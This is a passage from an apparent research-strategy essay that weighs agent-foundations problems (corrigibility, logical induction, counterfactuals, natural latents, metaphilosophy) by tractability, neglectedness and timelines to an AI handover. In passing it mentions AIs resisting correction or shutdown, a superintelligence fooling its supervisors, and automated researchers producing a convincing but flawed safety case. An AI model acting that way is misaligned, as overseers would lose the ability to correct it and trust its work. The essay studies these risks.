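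The commenter agreed that this was a disadvantage and restated it as a question of who gets to decide when and how to correct the AI. Even if philosophers found the right answers and built them in, the public could demand that someone use the correction mechanism to replace them with wrong ones. The commenter thought Dai was too pessimistic about solving this, and proposed raising living standards everywhere, searching the world for philosophical talent with a validated test, and letting the winners work in isolation from public pressure. To keep them honest, society could form twenty groups, pick one at random and wait thirty years before acting on its conclusions.

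The weak point of this scheme is the test, because its designers would validate it against other people's rankings of philosophers and so would already have to know whose judgement of philosophy to trust. Another participant objected more broadly that whatever system controls a corrigible AI becomes the system people have to align.

Dai had made a related point about competition in the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). If several companies sell AIs, each will probably have to make its product obey the customer. Every user, not just a few overseers, would then have to be cautious about philosophy.

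Dai also doubts that Thornley's map of arguments would help as much as it seems. If every claim has five serious replies, a map ten levels deep has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, entries at the bottom level alone. Somebody has to decide which branches to explore, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach opposite conclusions. Meanwhile, AI would be raising urgent new questions about how to use new technology. Dai expects that many people would be very tempted to let the AIs draw the conclusions, which would require the AIs to have good philosophical judgement after all.

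Dai is right that corrigibility doesn't remove the problem, but it does change what people need before the handover. They would need corrigibility itself, an acceptable answer to who does the correcting, and a way to stop anyone from making irreversible choices in the meantime. Who does the correcting is at least as much a question for political institutions as for agent foundations. To prevent irreversible choices, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, an agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems until there has been time to think. A similar rule could forbid AIs from making binding commitments about acausal trade. If all three needs were met, most of decision theory and anthropics could wait.

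It might not hold, because developers may not build the kind of assistant that Thornley expects. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* argues that Anthropic's description of Claude's intended character already seems to endorse some departures from corrigibility. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt expects that companies will have to defer to AIs on more and more decisions to stay competitive. He uses "defer" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage other risks and make strategic decisions. He thinks this is safest with AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. If people follow that advice, the first AIs in charge might be little better at philosophy than their makers.

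In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith likewise expects AIs to face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. So the case for postponing philosophy is strong if people keep making the decisions, but weakens as they hand more of them over to AIs.

### How near the handover looks

All these deadlines depend on a date that nobody knows. OpenAI, at least, has planned for it to come soon. In October 2025 it announced goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company may set a target partly to motivate its staff or impress investors.

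The handover may be hard to recognise as it happens, because each step towards it could look modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that very rapid progress has begun, such as AIs having automated 50% of machine learning researchers' labour.

That would not necessarily be the handover, because the other half of the work may be harder to automate. Agents that can write the code but can't yet judge the results might do much of a company's work without being ready to take over its direction.

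In a 2025 interview, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance to a stricter event, that within four years AI would be able to do everything needed to run an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in February 2025 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in mid-2030. The Metaculus question includes robotics tests, which an AI wouldn't have to pass to do AI research.

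Surveys of AI researchers have produced later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. But an AI could do most AI research long before it was better than people at everything, so this forecast is compatible with a much earlier handover. A similar survey the year before gave a date of 2060, so the estimate is also not very stable.

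The date also depends partly on what people decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments could slow the fastest progress by requiring companies to test their AIs for alignment and dangerous capabilities before releasing them. They add that such rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they could help the countries that ignored them.

Someone choosing a research problem needs to consider the whole range of dates when the handover might come. Suppose it has a 50% chance of coming by the end of 2028, a 30% chance between 2029 and 2035, and a 20% chance later. A project that starts now and takes two years has at least a 50% chance of finishing in time. A nine-year project has about a 20% chance, so it would need to be roughly two and a half times as valuable to be as good a choice.

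Even that comparison may overstate the case for the longer project. If the handover is 25 years away, someone could start the same nine-year project in 2035 and still finish in time, so starting now matters less. The case is stronger if the project produces something useful along the way. Two years of work on Vingean reflection might yield no theorem but could still leave a few people better able to judge the first successor that an AI designs.

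## Tractability: whether more work would solve the problem

A two-year project can finish before the handover only if two years of work are enough to solve the problem. A formula makes the definition of tractability exact:

tractability = (chance of a timely solution with the extra work − chance without it) ÷ amount of extra work

If one more researcher working for a year would raise the chance of solving the shutdown problem before the handover from 10% to 10.5%, the problem's tractability is half a percentage point per researcher-year. Nobody can observe these chances, so people have to estimate them from the kind of difficulty a problem presents and what earlier work achieved.

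### Three kinds of difficulty

For some problems, the hard part is finding a proof. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians understand the statement and agree on what would count as a proof, but nobody has found one.

In agent foundations, finding the right statement to prove is more often the hard part than proving it. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, the agent should clearly take the $10 bill over the $5 bill, but researchers have no agreed general definition of "what would happen if the agent took the five", so they don't yet have a precise claim to prove.

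For other problems, people already have several answers, and the hard part is **knowing whether a proposed answer is right**. For decades, philosophers have defended both one half and one third as the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Metaphilosophy is difficult mainly in this way, since a theory of good philosophical reasoning is itself philosophy that somebody has to judge.

Adding researchers helps least when nobody can recognise a right answer. Suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody proposes the right answer in time, and a 25% chance that people would then recognise it. The chance of a usable solution is 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. Doubling the number of researchers might raise the 40%, but it could easily leave the 25% unchanged, or lower it by producing more wrong answers to sort through.

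### What logical induction achieved

Logical uncertainty is the field's best example of a vague problem that became a precise one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) traces the problem back at least to 1950 and says a major obstacle was that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Without a clear standard, researchers had collected properties that a good reasoner should have. For example, a reasoner that can't quickly compute some distant digit of π should give a probability of about 10% to that digit being a 7. If it knows that two claims can't both be true, its probabilities for them should add up to at most 1, even before it can prove either.

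Garrabrant and colleagues found one criterion from which many of these properties follow. They imagine a stock market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell a share. Each day a slow theorem prover produces more theorems, the reasoner revises its prices, and traders look for mispriced shares. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

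Traders can profit from a reasoner's bad beliefs. If the reasoner prices a statement at 40 cents and its negation at 30 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 70 cents and eventually collect $1, without knowing what the statement means. If a statement's price stays below 90 cents even after the theorem prover has proved it, a trader who buys a share every day gains at least 10 cents each time, so the trader's profit grows without limit. The criterion forbids this, so the price of every provable statement must approach $1.

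Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It also handles statements about its own beliefs, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". If traders bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise, no price would balance the market. The algorithm avoids this by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes, which guarantees that some price balances the market. Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. This is a modest step towards Vingean reflection, although the later reasoner is the same algorithm with more computing time, not a new and smarter design.

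Garrabrant and colleagues called their result a partial solution, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, uses the same phrase. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody can compute in advance how long its probabilities will take to become accurate. It also can't direct its computation toward a particular question, so a mathematician who wanted a probability for Goldbach's conjecture couldn't make it focus on that.

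The algorithm also does little to explain how people invent theories. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, and they counted it as evidence for general relativity once he had developed the theory. A logical inductor finds new theories only by trying every quickly computable method of detecting patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that practical methods would follow, as they had from Solomonoff's uncomputable ideal of prediction. Machine-learning engineers now routinely combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. But Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that whether a fast approximation to logical induction would work was an empirical question, and that nobody had tested it.

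A team of five produced logical induction, a major result, about two years after MIRI's 2014 agenda listed the problem. This is good evidence that small groups can make progress in this field. It is weaker evidence about any other problem, since people remember logical induction because it succeeded. The result also addressed the part of the problem where mathematicians have an advantage, and it left open the questions about speed and focus that an engineer would ask first.

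### Why counterfactuals have been harder

Researchers might have expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to produce a good theory of counterfactuals too. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once the theorem was proved, assuming it false led to a contradiction, from which ordinary logic can derive anything, including 1 = 2. A deterministic agent faces the same difficulty when it considers what would happen if it took an action that its program rules out.

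Garrabrant and colleagues thought that, before a theorem was proved, a logical inductor would probably have reasonable beliefs about what would follow if the theorem were false, because it would still have to allow for that possibility. But they couldn't guarantee this. In the limit, a logical inductor gives zero probability to any disprovable statement, and its probabilities for what would follow from that statement might be unreasonable.

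A comparison with the stock market suggests why a guarantee is hard to find. Traders correct a bad share price because the shares eventually pay out. A bet on "if I take the five, I will get x" pays out only if the agent takes the five. If it never does, the bet is void, so traders neither lose money on a bad price nor profit by correcting it. The agent could occasionally take each action at random so that some of the bets count, but it would then learn only what happens when it acts at random, and trying an irreversible action even once could be disastrous.

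Researchers working on counterfactuals lack the test that made logical induction possible. A proof eventually shows which trader was right about a provable statement, but no later event shows what would have happened if a program had done something it could not do. People can still compare theories with their intuitions about cases, but theories that agree about the five-and-ten problem may disagree about Newcomb's problem. More work could therefore produce many theorems without producing anything people recognise as a solution. However, logical uncertainty also had no agreed standard until someone proposed a good one, so the lack of a test is a reason to rate tractability as low rather than zero.

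### What the natural latents theorem establishes

Ontology identification has a more recent formal result. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts translate into another mind's model of the world. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. For instance, X₁ and X₂ could be the states of two well-separated parts of a gas, and Alice's latent could be the temperature.

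Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the latent, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Once Alice knows the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one part doesn't help her predict the other.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone. Alice could measure the temperature in either part.

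The theorem covers any latent Bob might use that meets the mediation condition. Without knowing which one he uses, Alice can be certain that it determines her latent if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice can calculate her latent from either X₁ or X₂ and get the same value. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two calculated values are independent too. Since they are also equal, they must be constant given Bob's latent, which means Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, this guarantee requires redundancy, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and Alice's latent would have to be calculable from each.

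The theorem also allows for small errors in the two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias is equally likely initially, seeing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

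This is an advance in stating the problem, since it replaces a vague hope that minds will share concepts with checkable conditions. But meeting those conditions guarantees only that a translation exists. Researchers still have to find out which part of an AI's model corresponds to which human concept. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, and the two minds must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂.

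The assumption that both minds make the same predictions is a more serious limitation. Wentworth and Lorell found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that the guarantee can fail when the predictions match only approximately.

For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits. Alice thinks they are always independent, while Bob thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that X₂ is a copy of X₁. If Alice is right, each pair of strings gives her on average only about 0.0014 bits of evidence against Bob's view, so they could take a long time to discover that they disagree. Yet Bob has a nearly perfect natural latent, which is the shared string when there is one. This latent contains about 1,000 bits on average, and Alice has no corresponding concept. People and AIs never make exactly the same predictions, so a theorem for real systems would have to exclude cases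 like this.

Other critics doubt that the approach can lead to a general theory of concepts. Under John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update*, one commenter compared it to jumping from a few examples to a general theory, which Francis Bacon criticised Aristotle's followers for doing. The commenter thought the theory failed to distinguish particular objects, such as one tree, from categories, such as trees in general. Concepts like love and humour might also be natural for human minds but not for AIs, and the theorem would then be least useful for the concepts people care about most. Another commenter guessed that 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts, and thought looking for a formula for good concepts was like looking for a formula for a strong economy.

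Nobody can verify the figure of 10,000, but Wentworth agrees that a lot is missing. He writes that the theory covers what information a mind needs to pass on much more fully than how to represent it. The theory might also identify the variables in a high-level law, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, without giving the law that connects them. Applying the theory has been harder still. Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor based on natural latents, and later judged the project a mistake because it neither worked well nor taught them much.

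### A proof that had to be withdrawn

Even a precisely stated problem can take theorists months of work. Wentworth and Lorell have used two versions of the redundancy condition. In the "deterministic" version, as above, either observation is enough to work out the latent. The weaker "stochastic" version allows some randomness in the latent and requires only that X₂ add nothing to what X₁ reveals about it, and vice versa. Stochastic latents are relatively easy to test for in data. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one also exists, and offered a bounty for a proof.

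They then spent most of four months on the problem themselves and announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected it to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents" from then on. But one of the results the proof relied on turned out to be wrong.

Alfred and Jeremy also tried to prove the conjecture, having started a Dovetail project on natural latents to gain experience with the proofs. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they report that they failed but still believe the conjecture. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They thought an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two. In August 2026, a new post reused the original announcement's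 title with "Redux" added at the front.

The theorem about Alice and Bob does not depend on this conjecture, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, by a different author, gives another proof of the theorem's central step. Formal problems have the advantage that strangers can check the work, as both episodes show. Wentworth and Lorell have also offered prizes for other results, and *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* reports that they claimed one themselves. People can offer such a prize only if they can say in advance what would win it. The rules of a prize for solving metaphilosophy would be hard to write, because much of the problem has not been stated.

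### Problems of unknown difficulty

None of this tells a funder how much work a problem will need. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model for cases where nobody knows the answer even to the nearest factor of ten. He assumes that people solve a problem completely once their total work reaches some threshold, and not at all before then. Since they don't know the threshold, he treats each doubling of the total as equally likely to reach it, from the smallest plausible amount, x, to the largest, y. The chance of success by the time the total reaches z is

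ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose a problem remains unsolved after 100 researcher-years, and researchers think there is a 50% chance that a solution exists and needs no more than 10,000 researcher-years in total. If returns are logarithmic, another 100 researcher-years would have a 0.5 × ln(2)/ln(100), or about 7.5%, chance of producing the solution. The 100 after that would add only about 4.4 percentage points. Gaining another 7.5 points would require doubling the total again, from 200 to 400.

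An error in the upper limit makes little difference. If the limit were a million researcher-years instead of 10,000, the first 100 extra would still give a chance of about 3.8%, half the original figure. Cotton-Barratt concludes that if a problem may be soluble and might be easy, uncertainty about its difficulty can rarely change the value of working on it by much more than a factor of ten. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reaches a similar conclusion but makes an exception for problems that may have no solution.

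That exception matters a great deal in agent foundations. People who think good reasoning is inherently messy may put the chance that an exact theory of it exists at 1% instead of 50%, which lowers their estimate of tractability by a factor of 50. Arguments about whether such a theory exists therefore affect the estimate much more than arguments about whether finding it would take a hundred or a thousand researcher-years.

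The model also needs some changes before people can use it to rank these problems. Cotton-Barratt mostly considers discoveries like nuclear fusion, which would bring benefits every year, so extra work is valuable because it makes the discovery happen sooner. For a problem with a deadline, the total work done by that date matters instead. If people in the example expect to do 30 more researcher-years of work before the handover, one extra researcher-year raises the total from 130 to 131 and the chance of success by about 0.08 percentage points.

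The gain per researcher-year is lower in crowded areas, so multiplying it by neglectedness counts crowding twice. Cotton-Barratt avoids this double counting by measuring tractability as the gain from a given *percentage* increase in work.

A more basic limitation is that he assumes people would recognise success. After 100 researcher-years of work on Goldbach's conjecture without a proof, they know that 100 wasn't enough, but after the same amount of work on Sleeping Beauty, one of the existing answers may already be correct without their knowing it.

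Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields also tend to have logarithmic returns. For example, US spending on drug research has grown exponentially while the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed roughly level. Young fields may do better. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that in mature fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors. In new fields it grew with the square root of the total, so a field with four times as many people had twice as many first-rate ones. Agent foundations may still be young in this sense, though Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting first-rate contributors is a good way to measure progress.

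There are also reasons to expect worse returns. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case in which some lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others, and researchers can identify the promising ones fairly reliably. They would pursue the best ones first, and each later one would add so little that total progress would approach a ceiling.

### Work that can't be divided

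Cotton-Barratt's model depends only on the total amount of work, but ten people for one year may not achieve what one person can in ten. Let S be the number of years needed for steps that must follow one another, and P the number of researcher-years that n people can share equally. The project takes

S + P/n years

With S = 4 and P = 20, two people would need 14 years, ten people 6 years and a hundred people 4.2 years. If the handover were five years away, a funder could meet the deadline by hiring at least 20 people, but with S = 6, no number of people would be enough.

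Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents seems to have a large S. They described themselves as badly held up by the stochastic conjecture for most of four months, and expected a proof to unblock much of their later work. A second team could have attacked the same conjecture, but it couldn't safely have built on the answer until someone found it. Cotton-Barratt points out that even when people can divide a problem into parts, one part may contain nearly all the difficulty, so solving the others hardly helps.

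Early work on finding the right statement of a problem is easier to divide, because several groups can try different definitions at once. A funder might therefore start five small projects on counterfactuals instead of one large one. Tests of whether models resist shutdown are even easier to divide, because each team can test a different model. This gives experimental work on corrigibility an advantage if the deadline is near and money is plentiful.

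### What AI mathematicians change

AI systems could soon make proofs much easier to produce, but a person has to read any proof that isn't in a formal language a computer can check. If an AI wrote 500 ordinary proofs and one mathematician needed a week to check each, checking them all would take nearly ten years.

Checking is much faster when problems are chosen to have easily checked solutions. *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, from the research organisation Epoch AI's collection of open problems, asked for large mathematical structures without a certain property that is easy to check for. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Will Brian, who had contributed the problem, confirmed it. He had previously wondered whether the AI's approach might be possible. The AI answered a question that a mathematician had already made precise and thought worth asking.

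AIs can also do some alignment research that isn't mathematics. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AIs that proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the AIs had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

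Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the AIs' best ones. Giving the AIs the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results. The comparison somewhat favours the AIs, because it sets their best methods against the researchers' one-shot attempts. But it is still evidence that AIs can manage without expert guidance when a benchmark lets them measure their success.

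Agent foundations has few such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear criterion of success, and that people find many of them hard to supervise. Even if no AI was trying to sabotage the work, automated researchers might produce a convincing safety case with systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. This would be worse than failing to find a solution, because people would wrongly believe they had one and go on to build the next system.

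Wentworth expects human understanding to remain the main limit. He accepts that people will have to hand some research to AIs if time is short, but thinks they will still need to understand enough to tell real progress from "slop", work that looks good but is worthless. He therefore plans to keep working on foundations until very late. The experiment with automated researchers suggests instead that AIs will soon need little human direction, but it relied on benchmarks, rather than people, to identify real progress. His view is more convincing for counterfactuals and metaphilosophy, where nobody has a benchmark, than for the conjecture about stochastic latents, where a computer could check a formal proof.

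AIs may still help people find the right statement by quickly exposing wrong ones. A counterexample can be hard to find but easy to check, like the million-bit strings that refute a simple version of the natural latents theorem. People working on natural latents have already made some small use of AI for this. One of them posted a proposed counterexample to a bounty problem, with numerical results on which two language models, o3 and Opus 4, had independently agreed. The models' agreement was not enough, and the researcher later corrected the claim and verified the new version with handwritten code.

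How much automated proof speeds up a theorist depends on how she spends her time. If she spends three-quarters of it on proofs and calculations and a quarter deciding what to prove, an AI that did all the proofs and calculations instantly would make her at most four times as productive. In 2024, Wentworth estimated that he and Lorell would need to become three to four times as productive to feel that they were basically on track. Automated proof could provide that if proofs take up most of their time, but if they spend half of it looking for the right definitions, it would only double their productivity.

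## Neglectedness, and problems that decision-makers cannot see

An important and tractable problem may gain little from one more researcher if fifty others are already working on it. Neglectedness depends on future work as well as present work, but people usually measure only present work because they can count current researchers and have to guess the number of future ones.

The guess about a field's future growth can matter more than the count of its current researchers. Suppose two problems have eight researchers each, so they look equally neglected today, and the handover is five years away. If the first group grows by 21% a year and the second shrinks by 20% a year, the first will do about 61 researcher-years of work by then and the second about 27.

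The technical AI safety workforce has grown by about 21% a year, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), but agent foundations has not kept up.

### People, papers, money and progress

The growth analysis covers 70 technical organisations and estimates that those still active employ the equivalent of 620 full-time people. Only three of these are in its agent-foundations category: Dovetail (five people), Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL (two) and Orthogonal (one). Together they have about 1.3% of the total staff. MIRI's team of ten is in the same category but is marked as closed in 2024, so on these figures agent foundations lost more than half its staff while the rest of the field grew.

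A commenter objected that the analysis measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, and its author agreed. Many academics do relevant research without calling it AI safety. Leaving them out matters a great deal for decision theory and anthropics, which philosophers have studied for decades in university departments that no list of safety organisations would include. The analysis also has no entry for Abram Demski, who continued his research after leaving MIRI, so it exaggerates the fall in the number of researchers.

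The categories also leave out some people who work on agent foundations. Vincent Conitzer's eight-person laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University is in the multi-agent alignment category, but the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024), a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, gave it $500,000 to work on the foundations of decision theory and game theory. Moving this laboratory to the agent-foundations category would double that category's staff.

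The size of the whole field is just as uncertain. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models until their outputs improve. Most of them are on the teams that finish training models at large companies. The growth analysis puts the combined technical safety staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at only 85. Agent foundations could make up 1% of the field or much less, depending on whether ordinary work on making a chatbot behave counts as safety research.

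Arb Research also counts written work, meaning papers and blog posts from the year to 30 November 2025. These are its figures for the agendas closest to agent foundations, with two popular ways of studying the inside of a trained network for comparison:

| Agenda | Papers and posts | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent foundations | 10 | no estimate |
| Tiling agents | 4 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions (includes natural latents) | 10 | 1–10 |
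| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy's programme) | 6 | 3 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | 10 | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility | 9 | 1–10 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 |

Counting papers makes theory look less neglected than counting people does. Kosoy's programme produced two items per person, while reverse engineering produced at most one for every three people. This may be partly because a theorist can publish a short post alone, whereas an experiment often needs a team. Paper counts also leave out unsuccessful work. Someone who spends a year trying to define counterfactuals and fails may publish nothing, although other researchers would benefit from knowing what didn't work.

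The staff estimates are rough. In a comment on the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), Altair corrected the estimate for his own group from "1–10" to an average of two. The midpoint of that range would have overstated the group's size almost threefold. For tiling agents, the current form of research on Vingean reflection, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* gives the same range but names only Demski.

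Funding would be a useful third measure, but Arb Research does not collate it, and nobody seems to have published a 2026 total for agent foundations. In a neighbouring field, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $10 million for research on the risks of large numbers of interacting AI agents, with individual grants of up to $1 million. Some theorists who study how copies of a model treat each other might qualify, so that part of decision theory may soon be less neglected than the 2025 counts suggest.

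Companies tend to fund work on dangers that their leaders already recognise. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, reports more than $5 million for 11 projects, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. But spending is a poor guide to how crowded a field is. A mathematician needs little more than a salary, while someone who experiments on large models also needs expensive computing, so a field with ten times the money may have only three times the people.

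The last measure, technical progress, has the advantage of showing whether the work achieved anything. When someone asked Wei Dai whether people outside MIRI's circle had made progress on the problems he had publicised, he replied that not much came to mind. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, had worked on decision theory and acausal trade, but he wasn't sure how much of this was progress. Paul Christiano had proposed answers to some of Dai's criticisms of his alignment plan, but Dai doubted they worked. A lack of progress may mean that few people have tried, or that many have tried and found the problem very hard, so it's a good measure of neglect only alongside some estimate of effort.

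### What 24 agendas on fragile value means

Arb Research also matched its agendas to a list of difficulties in alignment, based on one that the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) published in 2023. *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and six to the problem that a capable agent has reasons to resist correction. These counts do not by themselves show that corrigibility is four times as neglected as the specification of values.

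That would be a mistake, because an agenda gets a label if the reviewers' best guess is that its success would help with the problem, even if nobody on the agenda is studying the problem directly. The 24 agendas labelled for fragile values include activation engineering, which changes a network's internal activity to steer its behaviour, and debate, in which AIs argue against each other so that a human judge can get reliable work out of them. Either might help people give an AI acceptable values, but neither is an attempt to work out what human values are.

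Researchers sometimes disagree with the labels reviewers give their work. In 2024 Altair rejected a label the reviewers had given his agenda, explaining that he wanted to understand most of the listed problems better rather than solve them.

The list has no agendas for the problem that a plan good enough to prevent catastrophe may be too complicated for people to understand. But it has 26 for the problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and several of these, including debate, are meant to help people judge work they couldn't check unaided. The first problem seems to have no agendas mostly because of how the reviewers separated these two similar problems.

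The process behind the counts also favours established subjects. According to the review's *Methodology*, the team collected more than 3,000 links, filtered them with a language model, then went through the rest by hand and kept about 700. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and acknowledge that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning topics on which someone can already write a paper. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) reported that one company's entry listed three of the company's outputs under invented titles and cited a critique that didn't exist.

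The review has no entry for metaphilosophy. There may be almost no work on it, or the work may consist of conversations and informal posts that don't look like an agenda. The first explanation is probably closer to the truth, but we can't tell from the missing entry whether more people *should* work on it.

### Overlooked or unpromising

Little work on a problem may mean that others have overlooked it, which is encouraging for a new researcher, or that they looked at it and saw no way forward, which is discouraging. Critch scored research areas for neglect in his 2020 survey, but such a score can't distinguish these cases without information about why the area is small.

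Knowing how many capable people have examined a neglected problem helps in judging whether it is promising. Suppose half of all problems that few people work on are promising, and a researcher who examines a problem takes it up 30% of the time if it is promising and 5% of the time if it is not. If nobody is working on a problem, the chance that it is promising is 50% if nobody has examined it, 42% if one person has examined it and declined, and about 4.5% if ten people have done so independently.

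The reasons people give for declining to work on a problem matter too. A researcher's departure is evidence against the problem if she left because she found a fundamental obstacle, but almost no evidence if she left because she couldn't get funding, since she would then have left a promising problem as well. MIRI's leaders withdrew mainly because they expected to have too little time, which is a good reason for others to stay away only if they expect the same deadline.

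Incentives can keep people away from a promising problem for years. In the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai cited a philosopher who thought several open problems in alignment were important but saw little interest in such work among AI researchers. A young academic who needs publications would have reason to avoid those problems even if they were tractable. But if nobody works on a problem whose solution would bring fame or money, the more likely explanation is that the problem is hard.

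Funders can also run a small trial, such as paying two people for a year and deciding beforehand what result would justify a second. The success of logical induction suggests that logical uncertainty had been neglected for reasons other than hopelessness. A failed trial is weaker evidence in the other direction, especially if the first useful step on a problem might take five years.

These tests give different results for problems with similar numbers of researchers. **Vingean reflection** has very few researchers, partly because it is hard; strong mathematicians at MIRI worked on it for years with limited success. **Metaphilosophy** has had little sustained attention and offers few rewards, so its low number of researchers is weaker evidence about its promise. A funder still has reason to begin with a small trial, because nobody knows how to recognise a correct answer. **Decision theory**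 isn't neglected in philosophy, but few people have studied how it applies to trained systems.

### Dai's argument from visibility

Dai thinks that neglect by one particular group deserves special attention. In November 2025 he divided safety problems into those that are legible to company leaders and policymakers, meaning obvious or understandable to them, and those that are illegible because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. He then argued roughly as follows:

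1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while a problem they can see remains unsolved.
2. Solving a visible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Leaders won't wait for solutions to problems they can't see, so earlier deployment leaves less time to solve those.
4. Work on highly visible problems therefore does little to reduce the risk to human survival, and may increase it.
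5. Work on hidden problems doesn't have this drawback, and making them visible is the most valuable work of all, since leaders will then wait for a solution.

For example, suppose a company will release a powerful AI as soon as it has solved every problem its leaders can see. Two visible problems will take three and five years to solve, and a hidden one will take seven. The company releases the AI after five years with the hidden problem unsolved. If researchers solve the five-year problem a year early, the release comes after four years. If they speed up work on the hidden problem by a year, it is still unsolved at the release. But if they make the leaders understand the hidden problem, the company waits seven years, until it is solved.

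The example also shows that the drawback Dai describes applies to some visible problems much more than others. Solving the three-year problem a year early would not bring the release forward, because only the last visible problem to be solved holds it up, and the company would still be waiting for the other one.

Another of Dai's reasons not to attack hidden problems directly is that developers may not use a solution if they don't see what it is for. He also warns that work on a problem can become harmful. If researchers make a hidden problem visible while others remain hidden, further work on solving it starts to bring deployment forward. Dai thinks they should then move to another problem, though their careers and organisations will push them to carry on.

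Dai also applies this to MIRI, whose public campaign concentrates on the danger of misaligned AI taking over. He suggests that if someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, policymakers who had heard only about that danger would see no further reason to hold back, even if many hidden problems remained.

A commenter thought that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had used much the same logic in a 2023 talk. Shlegeris imagined a company that was about to build an AI that could transform the world and was handling alignment as sensibly as it could, then asked what research done now would improve the company's plan. The commenter suggested that people who work on current models may accept Dai's reasoning but expect many hidden problems to become obvious as AI improves.

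This disagreement affects how we judge neglectedness. If companies will notice a problem two years before the handover, they may put hundreds of people on it, and one early researcher adds little unless the work needs more than two years. A problem that stays hidden until the handover won't get that effort. Corrigibility is a fairly good example of a problem companies would notice, since any executive can understand an AI that refuses to switch off. It is much harder to imagine a failed product launch that would make executives worry about anthropics.

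### Whether leaders wait

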